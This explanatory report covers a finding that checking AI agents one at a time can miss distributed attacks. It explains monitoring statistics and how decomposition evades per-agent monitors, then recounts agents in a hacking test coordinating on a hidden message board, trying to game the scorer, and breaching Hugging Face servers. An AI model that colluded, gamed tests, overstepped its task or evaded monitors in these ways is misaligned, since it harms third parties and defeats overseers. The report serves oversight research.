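# The UK AI Security Institute's finding that monitoring AI agents one at a time can miss distributed attacks

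## The finding and the terms needed to follow it

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, published a paper by Makins and colleagues. They found that monitors which examine AI agents one at a time can miss an attack when several agents each carry out part of it. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or browse the web as well as write text. Companies often run many agents at once and rely partly on monitors to catch the ones that do harm.

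Will Anderson summarises the paper more bluntly in a footnote to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), writing that monitoring the trajectories of individual agents "fails against decomposition attacks". A trajectory is the record of what one agent did, and a decomposition attack splits a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems deal with one another, adds that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring protocols check agents one at a time.

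The footnote gives no rate for "fails", which could describe a monitor that misses one attack in twenty or one that misses nineteen. The safe reading is therefore that this kind of monitoring can miss these attacks. The remark about current protocols is one researcher's impression, and he labels it as such. If he is even roughly right, the weakness is in the usual way of monitoring agents rather than in a particular company's product. The experiment's design and figures are in the paper by Makins and colleagues and are left out here because the general finding is enough for what follows.

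### The institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Keir Starmer's government renamed it in February 2025 to signal a focus on security risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that July, broke up the department. About two weeks after the paper came out, his government announced in the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet.

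The AI Security Institute says on its website that its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after their release, advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and does its own research. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the government has since promised an additional £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). One of its research areas, called control, studies how people can oversee AI systems that are "somewhat misaligned", meaning systems whose aims differ from what their developers intended. A study of what monitors miss fits within this area.

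The institute can measure and warn, and it has some access to decision-makers. In November 2026 Burnham read from a letter it had sent him to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain about this second point. The letter covers much more than monitoring and adds no evidence about distributed attacks.

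### One coding task, from instruction to review

Suppose a bug in a small company's website lets anyone log in by leaving the password box empty. (The example comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to testing agents by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.) A programmer describes the bug on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, and assigns the job to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. According to the documentation of Visual Studio Code, a code editor from which people can also assign such jobs, the agent first analyses the task and the structure of the code. It then makes its changes, runs tests and submits the result for the programmer to review.

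An **agent** combines an AI model, which on its own only produces text, with software that turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic calls this software a harness. For example, the model writes a command to search for the file that handles logins, the harness runs the command and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. The agent repeats this loop of planning, acting and observing until it finishes the job or gives up. When Anthropic's engineers evaluate an agent, they evaluate the harness and model together. Anyone worried about harm has reason to do the same, because a model that can only read files is much less dangerous than the same model with the power to delete them.

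All this happens in a **sandbox**, a closed computing environment meant to confine the agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot gets its own temporary development environment, where it can explore and change the code. If it breaks something there, the damage is to a working copy, so the website stays up.

Now suppose the programmer has nine other bugs and assigns all ten on the same morning. Ten **instances** of the same model are then running, each with its own task and its own record. The instance repairing the login page has no information about the one repairing the invoices unless something connects them, such as a message or a file that both can read. The instances also won't behave identically, because outputs vary from run to run. That is why Anthropic's engineers put an agent through the same test several times before they trust the score. People usually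 call each instance "an agent", and so does Anderson. When he describes agents acting together, he means several instances, which may all be copies of one model.

Each instance leaves a **transcript**, a record of its reasoning, its actions and the results its tools returned. For the login bug, the transcript would start with the programmer's description and include every search, every file the agent opened, the edit, the test results and a closing message. Programmers who use Copilot can open such a record in GitHub's session logs, which include the agent's reasoning and the tools it used.

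A transcript is a good record of what an agent did but a less reliable record of the results. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent ends by telling a customer that the flight is booked, but someone has to check the airline's database to find out whether a reservation exists. Similarly, if an agent says it has fixed the login page, someone has to check that the page works.

Part of the transcript is the **chain of thought**, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Here the agent might write, "The code checks the password only if the box has something in it, so I'll reject empty boxes first, then add a test." The chain of thought is often the most informative part of the transcript for detecting misbehaviour. If the agent cannot repair the login page and instead rewrites the test so that the broken page passes, someone who sees only the edit may take it for routine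 tidying, but the plan may be spelled out in the reasoning. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), from OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An earlier OpenAI publication, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), described using one AI model to read another's reasoning, which caught models subverting tests in coding tasks and deceiving users. It also reported that penalising a model for its "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent. A chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is therefore some evidence that the model behaved well, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the developer trained the model.

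A **monitor** is a person, a program or another AI model that examines an agent's work and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The programmer who reads the proposed repair before accepting it is a monitor. A second could be a simple program that raises an alarm whenever the agent opens a file unrelated to logins, and a third could be an AI model that reads the whole transcript. These monitors see different things. The programmer, for example, may read only the finished change and not the log where the agent explained itself.

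Anthropic's guide compares the same three options for grading agents' work, and its conclusions apply fairly well to monitoring. Programs are fast and cheap, but brittle when a case doesn't fit the expected pattern. AI models handle nuance better, but they cost more and do not always give the same verdict on the same case. Human experts set the standard that engineers use to check the models, but they are slow and expensive. A person can read everything ten instances produce, but with ten thousand, a person reads only what the programs and models have flagged, so the number of false alarms starts to matter. The **false alarm rate** is the share of innocent cases in which a monitor raises an alarm. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 innocent transcripts a day produce 100 alarms, and somebody has to look into each of them. The usual remedy is to set the monitor to ignore small oddities.

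### One at a time, or together

If each auditor at a firm checks only one employee's expenses, the auditors can miss a fraud that involves several employees. Suppose three colleagues take a client to dinner, one of them pays, and all three claim the full bill. Each claim includes a copy of a genuine receipt for a believable amount, from a day when the employee did meet the client, so each auditor reasonably approves it. An auditor who saw all three claims together would easily spot the fraud from the matching dates.

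More diligence would not have helped the three auditors much, because the sign of fraud is that the claims match, and no one can see a match by reading a single file. **Per-instance monitoring** of AI agents has the same limitation, since the monitor judges each instance from that instance's transcript alone. In **group-level monitoring**, the monitor judges the records of several instances together.

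Monitoring is per-instance when the monitor bases each verdict on a single transcript. An AI model that reads all ten of the programmer's transcripts is still doing per-instance monitoring if it judges each one separately, with no memory of the others. So are ten highly capable models that each read one transcript and share no information.

Reading records together has its own difficulties. Somebody at the firm must first work out which of several thousand claims belong together, and some matches will be innocent, as when three colleagues split a bill and the restaurant gives each of them the full receipt. The expenses case is also unusually clear-cut, because no single file holds any trace of the fraud. Agents that divide up a harmful project may leave a faint trace in every transcript, too weak to justify an alarm on any one of them. How much a joint check can detect is then a statistical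 question.

A **distributed attack** is a harmful project in which several instances each carry out a part. The definition doesn't specify who divides up the work, so it can be a human. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it labels GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. By Anderson's account, the group had Claude break the work into subtasks that looked benign, which other instances of Claude then carried out. Agents can also join forces without being told to, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

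### Three questions that are easy to run together

Different evidence bears on each of three questions: whether agents will act together to do harm, whether monitors will notice if they do, and whether anyone will respond in time if the monitors notice. People often treat a worrying answer to one as an answer to all three.

The first question is about the agents: what they tend to do, under which conditions, and how often. The second is about the monitors, and the institute's finding concerns this question. The third is largely about people and organisations, because an alarm only helps if somebody reads it, believes it, knows which instances to halt and has the authority to halt them. In the login bug example, there is time to act on an alarm, provided that no repair reaches the website until the programmer accepts it. When an agent works directly on a live system, there is no such pause,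 and even an accurate alarm may come too late to prevent damage.

To measure how often monitors miss attacks, researchers can assign some agents to attack and see what the monitors catch. Waiting for agents to misbehave unprompted would take too long, and nobody could count the attacks that everyone overlooked. Airport authorities run a similar test when they send an inspector through security with a dummy weapon in a bag. The test shows how often screeners miss the weapon, but not how many passengers carry weapons or how fast the police would come. Likewise, an experiment with assigned attackers bears only on the second question, how often monitors miss attacks. Even there, the evidence is limited, because an attack that researchers set up may be easier or harder to spot than one that agents would arrive at unprompted.

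Real incidents can also provide stronger evidence on one question than on another. Anderson points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so that episode is much better evidence on whether agents will act together than on whether working monitors would have noticed. GTG-1002 is more useful as evidence about monitoring. We can learn little from it about what agents do when left alone, because human hackers arranged for the instances to work together. Anderson counts the case as a failure of Anthropic's monitoring, although Anthropic did eventually discover the campaign and disclose it.

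The first two questions are related in one way. A company may run thousands of agents for a year without an alarm while checking them only one at a time. If such checks can miss a distributed attack, the lack of alarms is weaker evidence that the agents do not conspire than the company may think.

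## Why separate checks lose evidence that a joint check keeps

A monitor for AI agents usually processes each transcript in two steps. It first gives the transcript a **suspicion score**, which is higher the more the transcript looks like misbehaviour. It then raises an alarm if the score is above a **threshold**. A lower threshold catches more misbehaving agents but also flags more harmless ones, so the engineer who designs the monitor normally decides how many false alarms the company can accept and sets the threshold to match.

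Setting the threshold requires only a stock of innocent transcripts. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the engineer picks the score that one innocent transcript in a hundred exceeds. But the rate may change when the agents do a different kind of work. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested monitors on groups of AI agents acting as committees, where some members had secret instructions to push through a particular option. When they moved a monitor between committee votes and code review without changing the threshold, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and to 4% in the other.

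### Weak evidence adds up

Suppose 14% of agents that take part in an attack open a file unrelated to their task, and 10% of innocent agents do the same. Opening such a file is then 1.4 times as likely for an involved agent as for an innocent one. This number is the **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability of the evidence if the agent is involved divided by its probability if the agent is innocent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help distinguish involved agents from innocent ones. A ratio of 1.4 is slightly incriminating, but too weak to justify halting an agent.

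If the pieces of evidence are independent, so that one innocent agent's oddities don't make another's more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. Twenty-five transcripts with a ratio of 1.4 each have a joint ratio of about 4,500. Engineers usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Each transcript here contributes 0.34, and the 25 add up to 8.4. A transcript more typical of an innocent agent than of an attacker has a negative logarithm, which lowers the total.

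The joint ratio is also the best quantity to set a threshold on. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other test with the same false alarm rate detects more attacks, provided that the engineer knows exactly how likely any set of evidence is with and without an attack. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to groups of AI agents. But even a large ratio is not proof. If only one group in a million is attacking, a ratio of 4,500 for a given group still leaves odds of more than 200 to one that it is not.

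### An illustrative example with 25 agents

In this example with invented numbers, a company runs 25 agents on one project. Each agent's suspicion score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for an innocent agent and 0.8 for an involved one, so about one innocent agent in five scores higher than the average involved agent. For now, either all 25 are innocent or all 25 take part in an attack, and their scores are independent. The company accepts a false alarm on 1% of innocent groups.

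Suppose the monitor judges each agent separately. If the engineer allowed a false alarm rate of 1% per agent, 22% of innocent groups would set off at least one alarm, because any of the 25 agents could trigger it. To keep the rate for the whole group at 1%, the engineer has to lower the rate per agent to about 0.04%, or one innocent transcript in 2,500. That puts the threshold at about 3.35. An involved agent exceeds it about 0.5% of the time, so there is about a 13% chance that at least one of the 25 does.

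Now suppose the monitor adds the 25 scores and compares the total with one threshold. (With these bell curves, the log-likelihood ratio of a score x is 0.8x − 0.32, so adding the scores amounts to adding the evidence.) An innocent group's total varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and a threshold of 11.6 gives false alarms 1% of the time. An attacking group's total averages 20 and exceeds the threshold about 95% of the time.

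On the same transcripts and at the same false alarm rate, the separate checks detect 13% of attacks and the joint check detects 95%. Adding up 25 scores multiplies the signal by 25 but the noise by only 5, because independent random variations partly cancel. The separate checks lose this benefit because they compare each score with a threshold instead of adding the scores together. With a threshold of 3.35, a score of 3 and a score of −3 both produce "no alarm", and in a typical attack all 25 agents get that result.

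Yes-or-no verdicts can preserve much of the evidence if the monitor counts them across the group. For example, it could flag every agent that scores above 0.4 and raise an alarm only if it has flagged at least 15 of the 25. It would flag about a third of innocent agents and two thirds of involved ones, which gives a false alarm rate of about 0.8% for the group and a detection rate of about 79%. Most of the gap between 13% and 95% therefore comes from acting on each verdict alone, and much less of it comes from reducing each transcript to a yes or no.

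Radar engineers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended classical detection theory to sensors in different places. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, call that work seminal and explain that distributed radar drove the field when transferring data was expensive. A station could not send everything it observed, so engineers had to decide what to put in a short message. For two sensors with independent observations, Tenney and Sandell concluded that each should compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold.

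*Decentralized Detection*, a later survey of the theory by John Tsitsiklis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the messages that most help a central decision-maker can be very poor decisions in their own right. For example, a monitor with a threshold of 0.4 flags a third of innocent agents, which is too many for it to be a good alarm on its own. The survey also shows that the probability of error falls exponentially as the number of sensors grows, even if each sends only one bit. Allowing four or five possible messages instead of two can bring the result very close to full pooling. An engineer who wants to keep existing per-agent monitors may therefore be able to preserve most of the evidence in the scores by having each monitor report "clean", "slightly odd", "odd" or "very odd".

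Tsitsiklis also finds that when there are many sensors, a chain in which each passes a short message to the next generally does worse than an arrangement in which all of them send their messages to one place. A monitor that read transcripts in sequence and carried forward only a one-word verdict would have much the same weakness.

The company can also check before all 25 agents have finished. Repeated checks normally raise the false alarm rate, because each one gives an innocent group another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy based on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the joint likelihood ratio reaches 100, at most 1% of innocent groups will ever trigger one, however often it checks. The monitor loses some sensitivity in the example, with a detection rate of at least 80%, compared with 95% for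 a single check at the end.

### Shared errors

Real scores will rarely be independent. Suppose one AI model scores all 25 transcripts, and the project's code has an unusual style that the model mistakes for a sign of tampering. All 25 scores rise together, so adding them doesn't cancel the error.

Even a weak correlation makes the pooled check much less reliable. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1 and the engineer raises the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, the pooled detection rate drops from 95% to about 44%. An engineer who overlooked the correlation and kept the old threshold would get false alarms on about 10% of innocent groups.

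A standard formula converts n correlated scores into an equivalent number of independent ones: n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. In the example, 25 scores are equivalent to about seven independent ones. Adding agents would help only a little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Even with unlimited agents, all involved in the attack, the detection rate would not rise above about 58%.

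Several studies have measured shared errors among AI models that judge the same material. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

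These figures apply most directly to a company that has several models read each transcript and treats their agreement as confirmation. Ten models that all approve a transcript may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones. The figures apply less directly to the 25 agents, because the monitor scores a different transcript for each agent and its errors may therefore overlap less. The engineer would have to measure how much less on the company's own innocent transcripts.

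### When only a few agents take part

Pooling also works badly when most of the agents in the pool are not involved in the attack. If only 5 of the 25 are involved and the scores are again independent, adding up all 25 scores detects the attack about 6% of the time, because the other 20 add noise and no signal. Separate thresholds detect it about 3% of the time. An engineer who knew which five agents to pool would detect it about 30% of the time. Knowing the group also matters for the institute's finding, because according to Mohsin and Rahman, the attack gets past separate checks unless the defender knows which instances belong together.

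Without that knowledge, the engineer has to search the 53,130 possible groups of 5 among the 25 agents, and some of those groups will score high by chance. When all 25 agents are innocent, the five highest scores total about 6.7 on average, while the scores of five real attackers total only 4 on average. The threshold therefore has to be much higher for a search than for one known group, and most of the 30% disappears.

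If the engineer doesn't know the size of the group either, there are more than 33 million possible groups of two or more. The Neyman–Pearson lemma no longer determines which test to use, because it requires a single, fully specified alternative to innocence. Rose and colleagues discuss using either the likelihood ratio of the most suspicious group or the average of the ratios for all the groups. They know of no test that is best in every case and think it likely that none exists. In their experiments, no method performed best across all the models and tasks.

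Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, worked out when it is possible to detect a few weak signals among many scores that are only noise. They begin with a story from the statistician John Tukey, in which a psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin make this comparison at many thresholds and use the most statistically significant difference, a method they call higher criticism. Applied to AI agents, it can detect an excess of moderately suspicious agents even if none is suspicious enough to accuse individually.

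The best method depends on how many agents take part in the attack. Donoho and Jin's results are for weak signals and very large numbers of scores. Ronald Fisher's classical method of adding up all the evidence fails when the number taking part is below roughly the square root of the total. Using only the highest score works as well as any other method when the number is below roughly the fourth root. In between, counting moderately high scores can beat both. For a million agents, these limits are 1,000 and about 32. These results are only a rough guide for 25 agents, but the sum in the example stopped being useful at about 5, the square root of 25.

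One of Donoho and Jin's simulations has a million scores, of which 1,000 come from a bell curve shifted upwards by about 2. About 24 scores would exceed 4.07 if every agent were innocent, and about 44 would if the thousand were involved. By a rough calculation, at a false alarm rate of 1%, counting the scores above 4.07 would detect the attack about 90% of the time, compared with 39% for the sum of all the scores and 17% for the highest score. A company would then have good reason to investigate but no particular agent to halt, because more than half of the 44 agents above the threshold would be innocent and it couldn't tell which from their scores. Donoho and Jin describe a range of cases like this, in which it is possible to detect that some signals are present but not to pick them out.

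All this concerns weak signals, and pooling may add nothing when every involved agent stands out on its own. Mohsin and Rahman's committees had three to eight members, and their strongest monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. At a false alarm rate of 1%, acting on the highest single score caught 86% of the collusion attempts. A rule that added up the log-likelihood ratios of the suspicious agents caught 85%, and a rule that searched for a group scoring well above the rest caught 76%. The probe mostly detected which agents had received the secret instruction, and since every colluder had received it, one high score was usually enough to catch the attempt.

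### More agents, more chances of a slip

Spreading an attack over more agents could plausibly make it easier to catch, because each extra agent is another chance for something to go wrong. If each agent has a fixed 5% chance of giving itself away, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 40%, and investigators who have caught one agent can start looking for the others. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, a lone colluder was the hardest case to detect.

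Recruits can also refuse. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the secret instruction but let them decide whether to join in, 1,802 did and 560 refused. An agent's refusal to conspire is about the strongest evidence against the group that a transcript can contain, if the monitor can see that part.

The chance of detecting each agent may not stay fixed as more agents share the job, because an agent that does a tenth of the work will often have less to give away. Suppose an agent that did the whole job alone would face a 30% chance of detection. With ten agents, the chance of catching at least one is higher than that only if each has more than about a 3.5% chance of giving itself away. At 1% each, the combined chance is under 10%. Roughly, the attackers gain if the chance per agent falls faster than the number of agents rises. In the committees there was little reason for it to fall, since each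 colluder carried the complete instruction however many partners it had. In the 25-agent example the chance per agent was only about 0.5%, so the combined chance was just 13%.

Shared errors also weaken this argument, because the 40% figure assumes ten independent chances. If ten copies of one model make the same kind of slip and the same monitor reads all their transcripts, a monitor that misses one slip may miss them all, and the true figure could be close to 5%. Only experiments or real cases can show how fast the chance per agent falls. Until someone has measured this for a given kind of attack, engineers have no sound basis for assuming that more agents are safer or riskier.

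### Harm that shows only in the combination

Sometimes no single transcript contains any evidence of an attack, so adding up the transcripts' scores doesn't help. In the example of the three expense claims for one dinner, the fraud could be detected only by comparing the claims.

The correlation that was a nuisance when the engineer was adding up scores can also be evidence, and separate scores miss it. Suppose two transcripts each contain a detail that takes form A half of the time and form B the other half. The details are unrelated if the agents are innocent and always match if the agents are acting together. Each form is then equally common among innocent and involved agents, so each transcript by itself has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the scores add up to 0 however many transcripts there are. But a match between the two transcripts has a likelihood ratio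 of 2, because involved agents match every time and innocent agents match half of the time. Ten independent matches have a ratio of 1,024.

Tsitsiklis gives a related example. Two sensors observe the same number between 1 and 4, and each may send one yes-or-no message to a receiver. If one reports whether the number is 1 or 2, and the other reports whether it is 1 or 3, the receiver can work out the number exactly. If each sensor instead reports only whether the number is above some threshold, which is the best approach with independent observations, the receiver can't always identify the number. Finding the best rules for dependent observations is NP-complete, even with two sensors and yes-or-no messages. This means that no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists expect is false.

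A suspicion score records how odd a transcript is but leaves out the details that might match another transcript. To catch harm that exists only in the combination of transcripts, a monitor therefore has to compare their contents as well as their scores.

Even a joint check cannot recover evidence that isn't in the records. In 57% of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder publicly argued for the colluding group's preferred option before the vote. To find out how many attempts could be caught from the public discussion, Mohsin and Rahman built a detector that combined every member's stated position from every round. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5% of the attempts. The colluders had made their arrangements in a private channel that the detector had no access to.

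## How agents meant to work alone came to act together

Mohsin and Rahman gave the colluding agents in their committees a secret instruction and a private channel. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents that the company had meant to work alone set up their own channel and organised joint projects on it. One of these projects became the attack on Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts, mostly with the help of AI models because there was far too much to read. OpenAI's own technical report, published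 the same month, largely agrees with their account of what happened but differs somewhat on why.

### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions prohibited any other route and warned that an agent taking one would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of work to measure the most its models could do.

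From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, each in its own sandbox, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were instances of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in the public version.

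Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to pass honestly, because the flaw named in the task could not yield the flag. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, which was usually how they came across one another.

### How the agents found one another

The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they could all fetch software packages from the same internal service. Wijk and colleagues explain that this service did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice traces of what others had fetched. Late on 8 July, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 realised it could use the service to leave messages for the others. It had concluded that its own task was impossible, and in its first message it asked for ideas.

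Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. On the first evening they mostly asked questions and asked for help. Later they mostly shared information and ideas, usually about how to cheat, although some agents with the same task worked together on the intended solution.

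Agents had used message boards before, and OpenAI traced the earliest to May, when it was still training models. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI erased the board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the service after an outage. Two days later the agents had two new boards. The first was little used, and PHASEONE10841 did not know it existed when starting the second.

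Agents in similar circumstances had much the same idea several times, sometimes without knowing of each other, so one agent's odd idea is a poor explanation. These cases were not entirely independent, however, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed. The model may have learned to look for such channels, or to make them.

### Assignments, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes on the research so far. The new agent decided that the agents were wasting effort by duplicating each other's work and began to hand out assignments.

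One coordinator issued hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while the coordinator was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

That is a lot of influence for one agent among hundreds, but the other agents still accounted for about 90% of the assignments. No agent had formal authority or was in charge of the whole group. When the attack on Hugging Face began, different agents took the lead in organising it.

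The agents developed conventions rather than a command structure. They named an "owner" for a piece of shared work and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with it. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to put it in place because only the owner was supposed to do that. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown so that others could object, and went ahead when nobody did. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

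Other attempts at coordination were much worse. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took silence as consent. Another mistakenly posted under a colleague's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who sent them, but at least one reader appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

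Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could teach the others something about the test. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. It went through with the experiment after another agent reminded it of the promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

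Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time to work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Within hours of the first message, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also examine their transcripts. They expected it to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit the flags. Most of their joint work over the next two days was an attempt to fool this second check.

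As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the second check. The agents could have passed with the flags they already had, so the projects that led to the attack were based on a mistaken belief about how OpenAI scored the test.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other attempts at such tests, which might include clues about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read some of the company's internal files. Once a second agent confirmed the discovery, hundreds of others dropped their projects and joined in. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% took part, and most of them joined quickly. The total over the whole period was about 700.

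The agents specialised in different parts of the attack, which they called lanes, and a few assigned newcomers to lanes. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process shut them down, but they do not know which one. The attack had also produced little useful information about the scorer, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them posted on the board that a credential had stopped working. The board remained, and a later set of agents found it and also began signing messages.

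The figure of over 90% is a share of only the agents already on the board, most of which had got there by looking for ways to cheat. Anderson points out that such agents may have been easier to influence, because the group gave them a justification for what they were already doing. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the board. The investigation shows how readily agents that were already cheating followed one another, but we can't infer from it how many ordinary agents would join an attack if another agent invited them.

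### Why they joined

The investigators had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason each agent gave. An agent could give several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
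| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The models also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60% of agents, it was to understand the scorer or see its code, and for about 30%, it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully and warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

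OpenAI puts more weight on the second motive and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The investigators' reading fits the circumstances better, because the agents already had the flags and many were convinced that their task had no legitimate solution. They lacked a way to get a flag past the check they had imagined.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies theories from criminology to this incident and several others. It uses verbs like "believed" only to report what is in an agent's reasoning, without claiming that the agent has a mind. Words such as "motive" and "convinced" are best read the same way here, and the table is best read as a count of what the agents wrote.

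Only a quarter of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, so most did not need to be told to join. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help with their task, but hoped to find something interesting to share.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged the problem and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. A third decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

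At least once, the group restrained a member. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed it because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. Such restraint was rare. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

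### Unsolvable tasks, long budgets and training to collaborate

The evidence is strongest for the unsolvable tasks as a cause. In all of OpenAI's evaluations, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from the unsolved set was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. (The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. Both figures can be right, since a model may get a correct answer by some other route.)

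However, an unsolvable task was not enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI distributed the tasks evenly among at least 20,000 agents, more than 4,000 had a task from the unsolved set, yet only about 1,200 agents ever used the board.

Working time may explain part of the difference. OpenAI gave the agents different allowances for reasoning, some far beyond what its customers can buy, and the agents with larger allowances were more likely to end up on the board. Because OpenAI set the allowances, this is better evidence that time matters than a finding that misbehaving agents ran for longer. An agent with more time can try all the honest approaches and still have plenty of time left to explore its surroundings. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist, and it reports that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

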